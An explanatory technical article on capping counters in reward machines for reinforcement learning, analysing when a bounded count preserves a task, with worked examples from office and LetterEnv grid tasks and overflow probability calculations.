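# Capping counters in reward machines: when a bounded count keeps the task and when it changes it

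## Counters, caps and finite reward machines

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a task by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. A designer must write the rule for giving those rewards, and for many tasks the right reward depends on earlier events as well as the agent's present situation. A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads events from the environment and gives rewards according to its current state, which represents the relevant part of the history. Having only finitely many states is a problem when the task depends on a count that can grow without limit, as in "deliver one coffee for every letter collected". Designers often cap the count at a largest value, K, and use the resulting finite machine. Whether the capped machine still describes the same task depends on the task, the environment, and what happens once the counter reaches K.

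### The environment and the reward machine

The usual model of the agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below one. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses an office as its running example. The states are the agent's positions on a grid, and the actions are moves in four directions. The agent picks up coffee at one kind of location and mail at another, delivers them to an office, and breaks any decoration it steps on.

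A labelling function L connects this environment to the reward machine. The designer lists the possible events in advance. After every step, L takes the old state, the action and the new state, and returns the set of listed events that just occurred. A move onto the coffee location gives the label {coffee}, and a move onto bare floor gives the empty set.

A reward machine has a finite set of states U, an initial state, a set F of terminal states, a function that maps the current state and label to the next state, and a function that sets the reward. In the general definition, each machine state has its own reward function over environment transitions. The "simple" version, which is enough here, assigns a number to each pair of machine state and label. Toro Icarte and colleagues use two non-terminal states to reward a coffee delivery. The machine stays in the first until the agent gets coffee,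 then moves to the second, where reaching the office ends the episode with a reward of 1. Breaking a decoration in either state ends the episode with no reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses an accepting state for success and a separate rejecting state for failure that the agent can't recover from. Capped machines will need both.

An agent that walks into the office earns 1 if it has coffee and 0 if it has none, so the reward is not Markovian over grid positions alone, but it is Markovian over pairs of position and machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that the environment and machine together form an ordinary Markov decision process on the product state space S × (U ∪ F), where every policy earns the same expected return as in the original task. If the machine also has counters, each product state combines an environment state,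 a machine state and the counter values, and the agent learns over these combinations.

### Adding a counter

A counter machine is a finite automaton with one or more whole-number counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero. Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023), in *Counting Reward Automata*, attached rewards to such machines. In their definition, a transition depends on the control state (the automaton's own state, apart from the counters), the label, and one bit per counter, which is 0 if the counter is zero and 1 otherwise. The transition selects the next control state and adds a fixed whole number, possibly negative, to each counter. No counter can fall below zero. Because the bit only shows whether a counter is zero, no single transition can depend on whether a counter is at 7 or 8.

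Suppose the agent must collect some letters, then deliver exactly one coffee for each, then leave by the exit. The events are "letter" (the agent picks one up), "coffee" (the agent delivers one) and "exit". Two control states are enough, u for collecting and v for delivering, with a single counter that starts at zero:

- In u, a letter raises the counter by 1. A coffee, if the counter is above zero, lowers it by 1 and moves the machine to v.
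- In v, each further coffee lowers the counter by 1. An exit with the counter at zero pays 1 and ends the episode in success.
- Everything else ends in failure with no reward: a coffee when the counter is at zero, a letter once deliveries have begun, an exit from u, or an exit from v with coffees still owing.

On the history letter, letter, coffee, coffee, exit, the machine moves through (u, 0), (u, 1), (u, 2), (v, 1) and (v, 0), and then outputs a reward of 1. A history with two hundred letters and two hundred coffees needs no more control states.

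### Why a finite machine cannot hold the count

A reward machine's future rewards depend only on its present state and the labels still to come, so two histories that require different rewards under the same continuation must lead to different states. If three coffees and an exit follow a history of three letters, the agent earns the reward, but if they follow a history of four letters, it does not. The two histories therefore need separate states. The same comparison works for any two different numbers of letters, so the task needs infinitely many states and no finite machine can represent it. The Myhill–Nerode theorem of automata theory gives the exact number of states needed by automata that accept or reject. The smallest such automaton has one state for each class of histories that have the same outcome under every continuation. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*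 (2011) contains a similar result for rewards. Any Markov decision process equivalent to one with history-dependent rewards has reachable states that map onto the classes of equivalent histories, so it has at least as many states as there are classes.

Writers on reward machines usually express the limit in terms of formal languages. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) equates the expressive power of reward machines with that of regular expressions, and Toro Icarte and colleagues say that reward machines cannot count how many times the agent has reached a state. That wording could mislead, because a reward machine can count to a fixed number such as five. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, state the limit more carefully, using the pattern of N events A followed by N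 events B. A designer can build a reward machine for any one value of N, but no single reward machine covers all of them. Letters and coffees follow the same pattern. A capped machine falls between those two cases, because one finite machine covers every N up to K.

### Building the capped machine

The construction turns the counter's value into part of the state's name.

1. Choose K. Replace each control state u by the K + 1 states (u, 0), (u, 1), …, (u, K). Keep one copy of each terminal state, since the count no longer matters there. The initial state is the old initial state paired with 0.
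2. For each state (u, i) and each label, look up what the counter machine does, taking the zero case if i = 0 and the non-zero case otherwise. If it moves to control state u′ and adds m to the counter, direct the new transition to (u′, i + m) and keep the reward.
3. If i + m is greater than K, that target does not exist, and the designer has to choose a rule. Under the saturating rule the machine ignores any increase beyond the cap and the counter stays at K, so the transition goes to (u′, K). Under the rejecting rule it goes to the failure state.

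With several counters, the same steps apply to tuples with one value for each counter. Bester and colleagues also allow a counter machine to move without reading an event, which an ordinary reward machine cannot do. A designer has to merge these silent moves into the transition before them, which is possible as long as the sequence of silent moves ends.

The resulting machine has no counter and is a reward machine in the original sense. Bester and colleagues used such machines when they compared their method with ordinary reward machines on an office task, where the reward machine needed one state for each combination of subtask and counter values.

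The table below shows the transitions for the letters and coffees with K = 2. It assumes at most one event per step, and a step without an event leaves the state unchanged. Every transition has reward 0 except the one marked.

| State | Letter | Coffee | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (u, 0) | (u, 1) | failure | failure |
| (u, 1) | (u, 2) | (v, 0) | failure |
| (u, 2) | saturating rule: (u, 2); rejecting rule: failure | (v, 1) | failure |
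| (v, 0) | failure | failure | success, reward 1 |
| (v, 1) | failure | (v, 0) | failure |
| (v, 2) | failure | (v, 1) | failure |

The two rules differ in one entry out of eighteen, the one for a third letter. Under the saturating rule, (u, 2) stands for "two letters or more", so the cap merges histories with two letters and histories with three, even though the task rewards them differently if two coffees and an exit follow. No history reaches (v, 2), because the coffee that moves the machine from u to v always lowers the counter, so a designer could delete that row.

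### What the cap buys

In return, the designer gets a finite product state space, provided that the environment is also finite. The table has six non-terminal and two terminal states, so there are eight combinations for every environment state, and this number grows with K. Bester and colleagues write the range of a bounded counter as starting from 1, although their counters start at 0. Including zero, a counter with cap K has K + 1 values.

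Finiteness matters because of how the simplest learning methods work. Tabular Q-learning stores one number for each combination of environment state s, machine state u and action a, as an estimate of the discounted reward that will follow. After a step that pays r and leads to s′ and u′, it moves the stored number some way towards

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, u′, a′),

that is, towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the standard convergence theorem for this procedure. The decision process must be finite and discounted, with bounded rewards. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. For each state and action the learning rates, which set how far the estimate moves, must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, so that the estimates can travel any distance they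 need to and the noise still dies away. Under these conditions the estimates converge to the optimal values with probability one. A finite environment with a capped machine satisfies the finiteness condition, so the theorem covers it without any change.

The theorem does not cover uncapped counters. Donnelly and colleagues built their reward machines from the Runtime Monitoring Language, a notation for checking the events of a running system against a specification, whose monitors can store numbers. They point out that the set of monitor states can then be countably infinite, and that standard tabular algorithms are no longer guaranteed to converge. They consider two ways to encode the monitor state. A finite vector with one position for each stored value may lose information that the task needs. Writing the number itself into the vector suits methods that approximate values with a function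 instead of a table, but the state space remains infinite, so the guarantee is not restored. Their experiments use settings that need only finitely many monitor states, so their results for tabular learning come from bounded counts. In one setting, the number to match runs from 1 to 10.

Learning need not fail without a guarantee, but Ayesta, Foss and colleagues (2025) show in *On the instability of local learning algorithms* that it sometimes does. Their states are pairs of queue lengths with no upper limit, and the agent has two actions, for example two different probabilities of sending an incoming job to one queue or the other. Always choosing one of these actions would keep the queues stable. Under certain conditions on how the actions push the queue lengths up or down, Ayesta and colleagues prove that online Q-learning is unstable, meaning that with positive probability the queues drift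 away and never return to a given bounded range. The instability arises because Q-learning is local, so each update changes only the table entry for the agent's current state. As the queues lengthen, the agent keeps reaching states it has never visited, where the table still holds its initial values, and the mixture of actions it tries there can push the queues further out. The proof is for queues that run indefinitely, so it does not carry over directly to letters and coffees, where the counter returns to zero each time the task restarts.

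Optimal values also remain defined when the product state space is infinite. In *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025) give their machines a stack, a memory that the machines read and change from the top and that can grow without limit. They note that value iteration, which calculates values from known transition probabilities, still converges to the optimal values because rewards remain bounded and, with discounting, each round of the calculation shrinks the error. The cap therefore provides a fairly specific guarantee, for agents that learn a table from experience. It also makes some checks feasible. Varricchione and colleagues propose bounding the stack, for instance by episode length, to test a property of the optimal policies that they could not test on infinitely many states.

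### Exact, permissive and conservative caps

The convergence theorem promises an optimal policy for the rewards that the capped machine pays. If those differ from the rewards the designer intended, the agent will converge on the wrong task with the same guarantee. The comparison with the unbounded counter can come out in three ways:

- An exact cap gives every history that can occur the same reward as the unbounded counter. Example: K = 2 in an office that never offers more than two letters in an episode.
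- A permissive cap rewards some histories that fail the intended task. Example: K = 2 with the saturating rule, where three letters and two coffees earn the reward.
- A conservative cap rewards only histories that meet the intended task, but leaves some that meet it unrewarded. Example: K = 2 with the rejecting rule, where three letters and three coffees earn nothing.

When the reward is pass or fail, every cap falls under exactly one of these headings. A permissive cap can still be too strict in other cases. Under the saturating rule in the table, for example, an agent that correctly delivers three coffees for three letters reaches (v, 0) after the second coffee and fails on the third.

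The terms classify histories, and an error in that classification may or may not change what an agent learns. If the agent can choose how many letters to take, it can collect one, deliver one coffee and leave, and the cap has no effect under either rule. If it must take all three waiting letters, it learns to deliver two coffees under the saturating rule but gets no reward to learn from under the rejecting rule.

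The words "that can occur" make exactness depend on both the machine and the environment. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) likewise compares reward machines only on label sequences that the environment can produce. It shows that if two reward machines disagree on any such sequence, they disagree on one no longer than the number of environment states multiplied by the numbers of states of the two machines. For example, in an environment with 50 states, if the letter machine with K = 2 (eight states, counting the terminal ones) and its counterpart with K = 3 (ten states) disagree at all, they disagree on a sequence of at most 50 × 8 × 10 = 4,000 labels. A designer could use this bound to check whether raising the cap by one changes anything. The bound does not directly settle whether K = 2 matches the unbounded counter, because the unbounded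 counter has infinitely many configurations and the product is therefore not finite.

A cap can also be exact in an environment where the count exceeds K. Under the saturating rule, the cap is exact if, in every control state where the counter can be full, all counts of K or more lead to the same rewards for every possible continuation. The cap then merges only histories that have the same future rewards.

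## Counting up to a threshold

In some tasks a count stops mattering once it reaches a fixed number. Donnelly and colleagues give an example in their work on the Runtime Monitoring Language. An agent moves around a grid on which some squares carry letters. It sees the letter A some number of times, N, and then the environment replaces A with B. After the agent has seen B, the correct next letter is C if N is less than M, a constant the designer chose in advance, and D if N is M or more. The agent fails the task if it sees a letter out of order.

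An ordinary reward machine can represent the task even though N may have no upper limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a reward machine suffices whenever the reward depends only on which of finitely many regular expressions describes the history. Two expressions are enough here: "fewer than M A's, then B, then C" and "M or more A's, then B, then D". The task is therefore regular for any fixed M, although Donnelly and colleagues use it in a demonstration of non-regular properties.

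### Why a cap of M is exact

The machine counts A's in control state u. After B, it waits in state c for the letter C or in state d for the letter D. The unbounded version has a state (u, N) for every N, and B leads from it to c if N is below M and to d otherwise. The capped version uses the saturating rule with K = M, so it has states (u, 0) to (u, M). A further A leaves (u, M) unchanged, and B leads from (u, M) to d.

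1. After N A's, the capped machine is in (u, N) if N is below M and in (u, M) otherwise. This holds at the start, and each further A preserves it.
2. If B arrives when N is below M, both machines are in (u, N) and both move to c. If N is M or more, the capped machine is in (u, M) and moves to d, as the unbounded one does.
3. After B neither machine uses the count, so they pay the same rewards from then on. A history without a B earns nothing in either.

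So the cap is exact, and because the proof assumes nothing about how many A's the environment offers, it is exact in every environment.

A cap of M − 1 changes the task. Take M = 3 and K = 2. The histories AA and AAA both lead to (u, 2), although the task rewards AABC and does not reward AAABC. The capped machine treats a full counter as a count of exactly two, so B leads to c and AAABC earns the reward. In general, the capped machine wrongly rewards M A's followed by B and then C. The cap is permissive, and the error affects many more histories. No transition leads to d, so the machine requires C after every count, and the agent will learn to go to C every time. The agent cannot avoid the problem by choosing a smaller N, because the environment sets N.

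A designer who noticed this could redirect B from the full counter to d. The machine would then be wrong only for the count M − 1. For example, with M = 3 it would reward AABD. The rejecting rule doesn't help, because it makes the cap conservative at every K that the environment can exceed, including K = M.

### How many states the count needs

Comparing histories as in the previous section gives the minimum number of states. Take two histories with i and j A's, where i < j ≤ M, and extend both with M − 1 − i more A's, then B, then D. The first then has M − 1 A's and earns nothing, while the second has at least M and earns the reward. Every pair of counts from 0 to M therefore needs separate states, so any reward machine for the task needs at least M + 1 states before B. The saturating machine has exactly that many, and c, d, success and failure bring its total to M + 5.

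Straubing and Weil (2010), in *An Introduction to Finite Automata and their Connection to Logic*, prove the Myhill–Nerode theorem that this count relies on. *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (2021) applies the same test to machines with outputs, a class that includes reward machines.

One of Straubing and Weil's examples is a coffee machine that charges 25 cents and takes coins of 5, 10 and 20 cents. In units of five cents, the threshold is 5, and the machine has six states, one for each sum from 0 to 25 cents. The machine gives no change, and a 20-cent coin added to 20 cents leads to the 25-cent state. It is therefore a saturating counter that can rise by more than one at a time.

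Donnelly and colleagues give M, instead of M + 1, as the number of values of N that a reward machine must distinguish. Their program for the task requires at least one A, so the values are 1 to M − 1, plus "M or more". The state before the first A is not included in this number. If zero is a possible count, that state also represents a value of N, and the number is M + 1.

A designer who is unsure of the smallest cap can start too high and remove the surplus states with a procedure that Straubing and Weil describe. It first marks every pair of states in which one accepts and the other does not. It then marks any pair from which some event leads to a marked pair, and repeats this step until a pass marks nothing new. The states in an unmarked pair are equivalent and can be merged. If M = 3 and K = 5, the procedure marks the pair (u, 2) and (u, 3), because B leads to c from one and to d from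 the other. It marks no pair among (u, 3), (u, 4) and (u, 5), so these three can be merged, which gives the machine with K = 3.

### Exact counts, ranges and remainders

Other conditions on N work similarly. A saturating cap at K is exact if and only if the correct letter is the same for every N ≥ K, because the machine treats every count above K as K.

Suppose that D is correct when N is exactly M, and C is correct otherwise. The correct letter last changes between M and M + 1, so the smallest exact cap is M + 1. With K = M, the machine would reward M + 1 A's followed by B and D. If D is correct when N is between L and M inclusive, the last change is in the same place, so the smallest exact cap is still M + 1. The lower limit L adds no states because the machine already has a separate state for every count up to M.

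The argument for the minimum also applies here. Adding enough A's to both histories brings the smaller count to the last value before the letters stop changing. The larger count is then past that value, so the two histories require different letters. If the smallest exact cap is K, the smallest machine therefore always has K + 1 states before B.

A saturating counter fails at every cap when the task depends on the remainder of N instead of a threshold. Suppose C is correct when N is even and D when N is odd. With K = 10, the counter still reads 10 after eleven A's, so the machine rewards C although eleven is odd. Raising K only delays the first error. Two states are enough for this task, one for each remainder, with each A moving the machine from one to the other. For a general divisor m, the machine needs m states in a ring, where the last state leads back to the first instead of to itself.

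| Condition on N, counting from zero | Smallest exact saturating cap | States needed before B |
|---|---|---|
| at least M | M | M + 1 |
| exactly M | M + 1 | M + 2 |
| between L and M | M + 1 | M + 2 |
| divisible by m (m at least 2) | none | m |

A finite machine that counts a single event can only have these two shapes or combinations of them. *Latvian Quantum Finite State Automata for Unary Languages* (2023) states the standard result that any regular language over one letter has an automaton made of a path of T states joined to a cycle of P states. A threshold is a path that ends in a cycle of length one, and a remainder is a cycle with no path. The condition "at least 100 and even" needs a path of 99 states followed by a cycle of two. A saturating cap can be exact only when P = 1.

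Straubing and Weil describe the same distinction algebraically. They call a finite structure aperiodic if, for some n, repeating any block of events n times has the same effect as repeating it n + 1 times. A saturating counter meets this condition because another A changes nothing once the count reaches its cap. In a ring of two or more states, every A changes the state, so the ring is not aperiodic.

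### What the comparison of specifications measures

Donnelly and colleagues use the threshold task to compare how much a designer has to write. They count "branches", defined as separate automaton states or counters that each explicitly represent a different value of N. A reward machine needs M of them. Their own language needs a constant number, because the specification stores the count in a variable and compares it with M in a single if–else after B. There is one branch up to the comparison and two after it. (In the program they print for M = 3, C and D are the other way round from their description of the task, which makes no difference to the count.)

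They also put counting reward automata, the counter machines of Bester and colleagues, at order M. The obstacle is the zero test, which cannot show whether a counter has reached M. Donnelly and colleagues consider two ways round this. The designer can copy the reward machine's states, or use M counters and raise them one after another. Both constructions work, but they don't show that the task requires M branches. In fact it does not, because Bester and colleagues allow a transition to add any whole number to a counter, and this permits a countdown:

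- On the first A, add M − 1 to the counter.
- On each later A, subtract 1 if the counter is above zero, and otherwise leave it alone.
- On B, wait for D if the counter is zero and for C if it is not.

For M = 3, the counter is 2, 1 and 0 after the first three A's and then stays at 0. The counter is zero exactly when N is at least M. If B can come before any A, the machine goes from the starting state to the branch for C when it does. One counter and a fixed number of control states are enough for every M, so the difference in order between the two formalisms disappears on this task. The Runtime Monitoring Language version may still be easier to read.

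The number of branches also doesn't measure how many states the agent has to learn over. Donnelly and colleagues give that number as |S| × |W|, where S is the set of environment states and W is the set of forms the specification can take as events arrive. In their program for this task, the stored count keeps rising after it passes M. With M = 3 and an environment that offers up to 200 A's, a tabular learner faces about 200 monitor states before B, compared with four for either the saturating reward machine or the countdown. The specification with the fewest branches can therefore leave the agent with the most to learn. Donnelly and colleagues report no training results for this task, so their comparison covers only the size of the specification.

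### Writing M and storing it

The size of a specification also depends on the length of M, so it isn't constant. Writing one million takes 20 binary digits, while a machine that counts to one million needs 1,000,001 states before B. Each extra binary digit in M roughly doubles the number of states.

In automata theory, regular expressions often include a counting operator, which lets an author write "R repeated k times" without copying R k times. *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025) notes that the operator only makes the encoding more succinct. *Succinct Determinisation of Counting Automata via Sphere Construction (Technical Report)* (2019) makes the same point about automata with bounded counters. Some software limits k. For example, a regular-expression syntax that Microsoft documents rejects repetition counts above 1,000, although it accepts unlimited repetition.

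A machine can also need far more than one state per count. *Succinct Determinisation* warns of a state explosion when the original automaton is nondeterministic, meaning that an event may lead to several next states. A deterministic machine, such as a reward machine, must then track sets of states. For example, to determine at every step whether an A occurred exactly M events ago, its state must record which of the last M events were A's, and there are 2^M possibilities. The threshold task avoids this because it has only one count to track.

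Reward machines can have a similar gap without any counter. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (2022) lets one reward machine call another as a subroutine. In one family of examples, each machine has three states and two transitions, and each transition calls the machine one level below. Replacing each call with a copy of the called machine turns a hierarchy of height h into a flat machine with 2^h edges, and none of its states can be merged. Twenty levels would give just over a million edges. But the saving depends on reuse. In another family, where each machine makes a single call, the flat machine has two states regardless of the hierarchy's height, while the hierarchy gets larger with each level.

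It isn't always necessary to build the large machine. In *LTL can be more succinct*, Lodaya and Sreejith add counting to linear temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events, and write the constants in binary. For the condition "more than q", their proof uses one case for each count from 0 to q and one for everything above, which is M + 1 cases when M = q + 1. For remainders modulo q, it uses q cases. Both numbers are exponential in the written length of q. But an algorithm can decide whether a formula is satisfiable by guessing a path one step at a time and storing only the current state, so its memory grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. Lodaya and Sreejith remark that practitioners already know that a binary counter adds little overhead to model checking, the automatic comparison of a system with its specification.

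When M = 1,000,000, running a reward machine takes little memory, because 20 binary digits hold the current count. Tabular learning needs much more, because the table has entries for every possible count. With 100 grid positions and four actions, the part of the table before B has about 400 million entries, and the convergence theorem requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state.

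Bester and colleagues use a method they call counterfactual Q-learning to reduce the experience the agent needs. After each real step, the method calculates what the machine would have done from every control state and counter value, and updates the table entry for each. The agent therefore does not have to see a million A's before it learns what to do after them. But the table is as large as before, and each step involves about a million updates for every control state unless the program restricts them to counter values it has already encountered.

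## Matching one count with another in a letter grid

In the threshold task, all counts from M upwards could share a state. When the agent has to repeat one action exactly as often as another, each count needs its own state, so a cap changes the task if the environment can produce a count above it. How much the task changes depends on how often the count exceeds the cap.

The usual test case is LetterEnv, a grid world that Bester and colleagues introduced with their counter machines and that Donnelly and colleagues adapted for the threshold task. The agent observes its position and any letter on its current square. One square starts with an A, which the environment replaces with a B once the agent has seen it N times, as in the threshold task. C and D stay on their squares throughout. The agent must now see A N times, then B, then C, and then D exactly N times (A^N B C D^N), and it again fails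 if it sees a letter out of order.

Bester and colleagues describe N as uniformly distributed over the natural numbers, but no such distribution exists, because infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to one. A program has to draw N from a finite range or from an uneven distribution, and this choice determines how much harm a cap does.

### The counter machine on three A's

The machine that Bester and colleagues draw is for a shorter task, A^N B C^N. It has two control states, one for counting up and one for counting down. Adding a state that waits for C gives a machine for the longer task:

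- In u, each A raises the counter by 1. A B moves the machine to w, provided that the counter is above zero.
- In w, a C moves the machine to v.
- In v, each D lowers the counter by 1. When the counter reaches zero, the machine pays 1 and the episode ends.
- Any other letter leads to failure, and an empty square changes nothing.

For N = 3, the machine goes through these configurations:

| Letter | start | A | A | A | B | C | D | D | D |
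|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control state | u | u | u | u | w | v | v | v | v, then success |
| Counter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last D needs an extra step because the zero test gives the same result for a counter at 1 as for a counter at 2. Bester and colleagues therefore add a transition that gives the reward and whose only condition is that the counter is zero. A capped machine does not need this transition, because the state (v, 1) already encodes that one visit remains, so a D can lead from there straight to success.

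In the task with letters and coffees, the agent ended the episode by leaving. Here the counter ends it, so a wrong counter value changes when the agent gets its reward.

### What the capped machine rewards

With a cap of K, the machine has 3K + 1 non-terminal states: (u, 0) to (u, K), (w, 1) to (w, K) and (v, 1) to (v, K).

Under the saturating rule, the counter equals min(N, K) when B appears, so the machine gives the reward after that many visits to D. It rewards A^N B C D^N for every N up to K. The cap is permissive because, for every larger N, the machine rewards A^N B C D^K, which has too few visits to D. If K = 3 and N = 5, for example, the history AAAAABCDDD earns the reward with two visits missing.

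Under the rejecting rule, the (K+1)-th A leads to failure, so the machine never gives a reward when N is greater than K, whatever the agent does afterwards. If empty squares are ignored, the machine rewards exactly K histories, the longest of which has 2K + 2 letters. All of them meet the intended task, so the cap is conservative.

| N | D visits the task requires | D visits before reward, saturating, K = 3 | D visits before reward, rejecting, K = 3 |
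|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | no reward |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | no reward |

The saturating cap does less harm here than it did with letters and coffees, where an agent that correctly delivered a third coffee failed. In the grid, the episode ends before the agent can make a visit that the machine would count as one too many. An agent trying to make all ten visits gets its reward after three.

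Raising the cap never removes the error. As with letters and coffees, every count needs its own state, so no other finite machine would remove it either.

The order of events matters as well. Bester's 2024 master's thesis uses a looser task, "Go to A the same number of times as B", as its example of what reward machines cannot express. Suppose the agent can visit the two places in any order and then leaves by an exit. A counter machine only needs to store which place is ahead and by how many visits, so a cap limits the lead, not the total. With K = 1 and the rejecting rule, an agent that alternates between A and B can visit each a thousand times and still earn the reward. The cap is conservative, since it rejects AABB, but the agent can still complete the task at any length. This is not possible in LetterEnv, because all the A's come before the D's and the lead always reaches N.

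### How often the count exceeds the cap

Varricchione and colleagues ran their pushdown reward machines on a version of the grid from Bester and colleagues' published code. This version uses the shorter task, A^N B C^N, and doesn't fix N in advance. Each time the agent sees the A, the square switches to B with probability 1/2. The calculation below is the same for both tasks, with C replacing D in the shorter one.

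N is greater than K only if the square does not switch during any of the first K visits. The probability of this is (1/2)^K, which is 12.5% for K = 3 and about 0.1% for K = 10.

Under the saturating rule, one can also ask how many of the required visits the agent skips. The shortfall is N − K if N is greater than K, and zero otherwise. For each j from K upwards, the agent skips visit number j + 1 exactly when the task requires it, which happens when N is greater than j. The expected shortfall is the sum of these probabilities:

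2^-K + 2^-(K+1) + 2^-(K+2) + … = 2^(1−K).

For K = 3 this is a quarter of a visit per episode, and for K = 10 about 0.002 of a visit.

If the square switches with probability p instead, the chance that N exceeds K is (1 − p)^K, and the expected shortfall is (1 − p)^K / p. The table compares p = 1/2 with p = 0.05.

| Cap K | N exceeds K, p = 1/2 | Expected shortfall, p = 1/2 | N exceeds K, p = 0.05 | Expected shortfall, p = 0.05 |
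|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.25 | 85.7% | 17.1 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.002 | 59.9% | 12.0 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.000002 | 35.8% | 7.2 |
| 136 | practically never | practically 0 | 0.09% | 0.02 |

A cap of 10 looks safe when p is 1/2, because N exceeds it in only about 0.1% of episodes. When p is 0.05, N exceeds it in about 60% of episodes. The reward machine does not refer to p, so a designer who moves it from one grid to the other gets no warning of this change. The designer would need a cap of 136 to bring the overflow rate back to about 0.1%.

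The average N is 1/p, so it rises from 2 to 20 as p falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Dividing the expected shortfall by this average gives (1 − p)^K again. The saturating rule therefore lets the agent skip a share of all required visits equal to the share of episodes in which the count exceeds the cap. With K = 10 and p = 0.05, that share is 60%.

Every value of N has some chance of occurring, so no cap is exact in either version unless a limit on episode length rules out the large values. With p = 1/2 and K = 10, a training run of 1,000 episodes will contain about one overflow on average. If N came from a uniform distribution over 1 to 10, a cap of 10 would be exact, but a cap of 3 would be too small in 70% of episodes.

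### What the agent learns under each rule

The environment sets N, so the agent cannot cause an overflow on purpose here, as it could if it chose how much to collect. The reward machine must track how many visits remain, but the agent's best behaviour does not depend on that count. The agent should return to the first square until that square shows B, go to C, and then keep visiting D until the episode ends.

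A saturating cap leaves this behaviour unchanged but ends the episode too early. If each visit to D stands for a delivery, the remaining deliveries don't happen, although the agent has learned nothing wrong. One remedy is to run the trained agent with the unbounded counter. This works if the agent's choices depend only on its position and the control state. It doesn't work if the agent uses a table with a separate entry for each counter value, because the table has no entries for values above K.

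The rejecting rule has a different effect, which depends on the reward for failure. If failure gives zero reward, the agent loses the success reward in every episode where N exceeds K, but it has no reason to change its behaviour. Many designers penalise failure, however. Donnelly and colleagues, for instance, give their agents 100 for success and −40 for failure in this grid. Suppose the counter is full and the agent can visit the first square once more. The square now shows B with probability p, in which case the agent can go on to succeed. Otherwise it still shows A and the agent fails. Ignoring discounting and smaller bonuses, the visit is worth 100p − 40(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 2/7, or about 29%.

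At p = 1/2, the agent should make the visit. At p = 0.05, the visit is worth −33, so the agent should avoid the square and let the episode run out. With K = 10, it would then complete the task only when N is 9 or less, in 37% of episodes. A cap whose only error is denying reward to some histories that complete the task can therefore teach the agent to abandon the task halfway.

### One counter machine against many reward machines

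Bester and colleagues used the longer task, A^N B C D^N, to compare their machine with ordinary reward machines. They measured how many environment steps each method needed to learn to solve the task, and reported the mean and variance over 40 independent trials. For the reward machines, they used two methods from Toro Icarte and colleagues. Both use counterfactual updates, and one also adds automatic intermediate rewards.

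No single reward machine covers every N, so Bester and colleagues built one for each value and trained a separate policy with each. A single counter machine covered all values, and training with it took far fewer steps in total.

The experiment doesn't include a capped machine, the alternative a designer would be most likely to consider. With K set to the largest N in use, a capped machine also covers all the values of N with one policy, and it has far fewer states than the separate machines combined. A reward machine for a single N needs one non-terminal state per letter of the pattern, or 2N + 2. For N from 1 to 10, that makes 130 states across ten machines, compared with 31 in one capped machine with K = 10.

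A capped machine should also learn about as fast as the counter machine. Its states are the pairs of control state and counter value that counterfactual Q-learning already goes through, so the updates after each step would be nearly the same. The result is therefore good evidence for using one machine for all values of N, but not evidence that the counter has to be unbounded.

Bester and colleagues also say that the trained counter machine can be used immediately for all tasks in the specification. This is true of the reward, which is correct for any N, but for a tabular agent it is true only at counter values whose table entries were updated during training.

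### Hiding the count instead of capping it

Varricchione and colleagues repeated the experiment on the shorter task with p = 1/2. Their machine keeps the count in a stack. It adds one symbol for each A and removes one for each C, and a marker at the bottom shows when the stack is empty. They trained four agents:

- one that saw only the top symbol of the stack, with ordinary Q-learning
- one that saw the whole stack, with ordinary Q-learning
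- one that saw the counter of Bester and colleagues' machine, with ordinary Q-learning
- one that saw the same counter, with counterfactual Q-learning.

Varricchione and colleagues paused training at regular intervals to run ten test episodes and record the rewards. The agent with only the top symbol and the agent with counterfactual updates did best, though results varied more for the agent with counterfactual updates. The other two agents improved only towards the end of training and did not catch up, although the researchers expect they would with more time.

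The conference version of the paper has six agents. Varricchione and colleagues added counterfactual updates for the stack, limited to stack contents that had already occurred in training, and gave them to two agents, one with the top symbol and one with the whole stack. These two learned fastest. The agent with the whole stack mastered the task, unlike its counterpart without counterfactual updates.

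The agent's success with the top symbol suggests that a designer can limit what the agent observes instead of capping the counter. Every symbol above the marker is the same, so the top one shows only whether the count is zero. The agent's table stays small, as it would with a low cap, but the machine still keeps the full count and gives the right reward for every N.

This works because the best action in the grid is the same whether two visits remain or five. The random switching may also help. Averaged over episodes, each visit to C has a probability of 1/2 of being the last, however many came before it, so a single table entry for "some visits remain" has a steady value to converge to. However, the convergence theorem for Q-learning does not cover such an agent, because it no longer observes the full state.

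Varricchione and colleagues give a sufficient condition for an agent to lose nothing by seeing only the top of the stack. States that look the same to the agent must have the same value and the same best actions. With discounting, this task does not meet the condition, because the reward is further away, and so worth less, with five visits remaining than with two. The best actions are still the same, which is enough for the agent to behave optimally. The condition is therefore not necessary, and a designer who relied on it would reject a method that works here.

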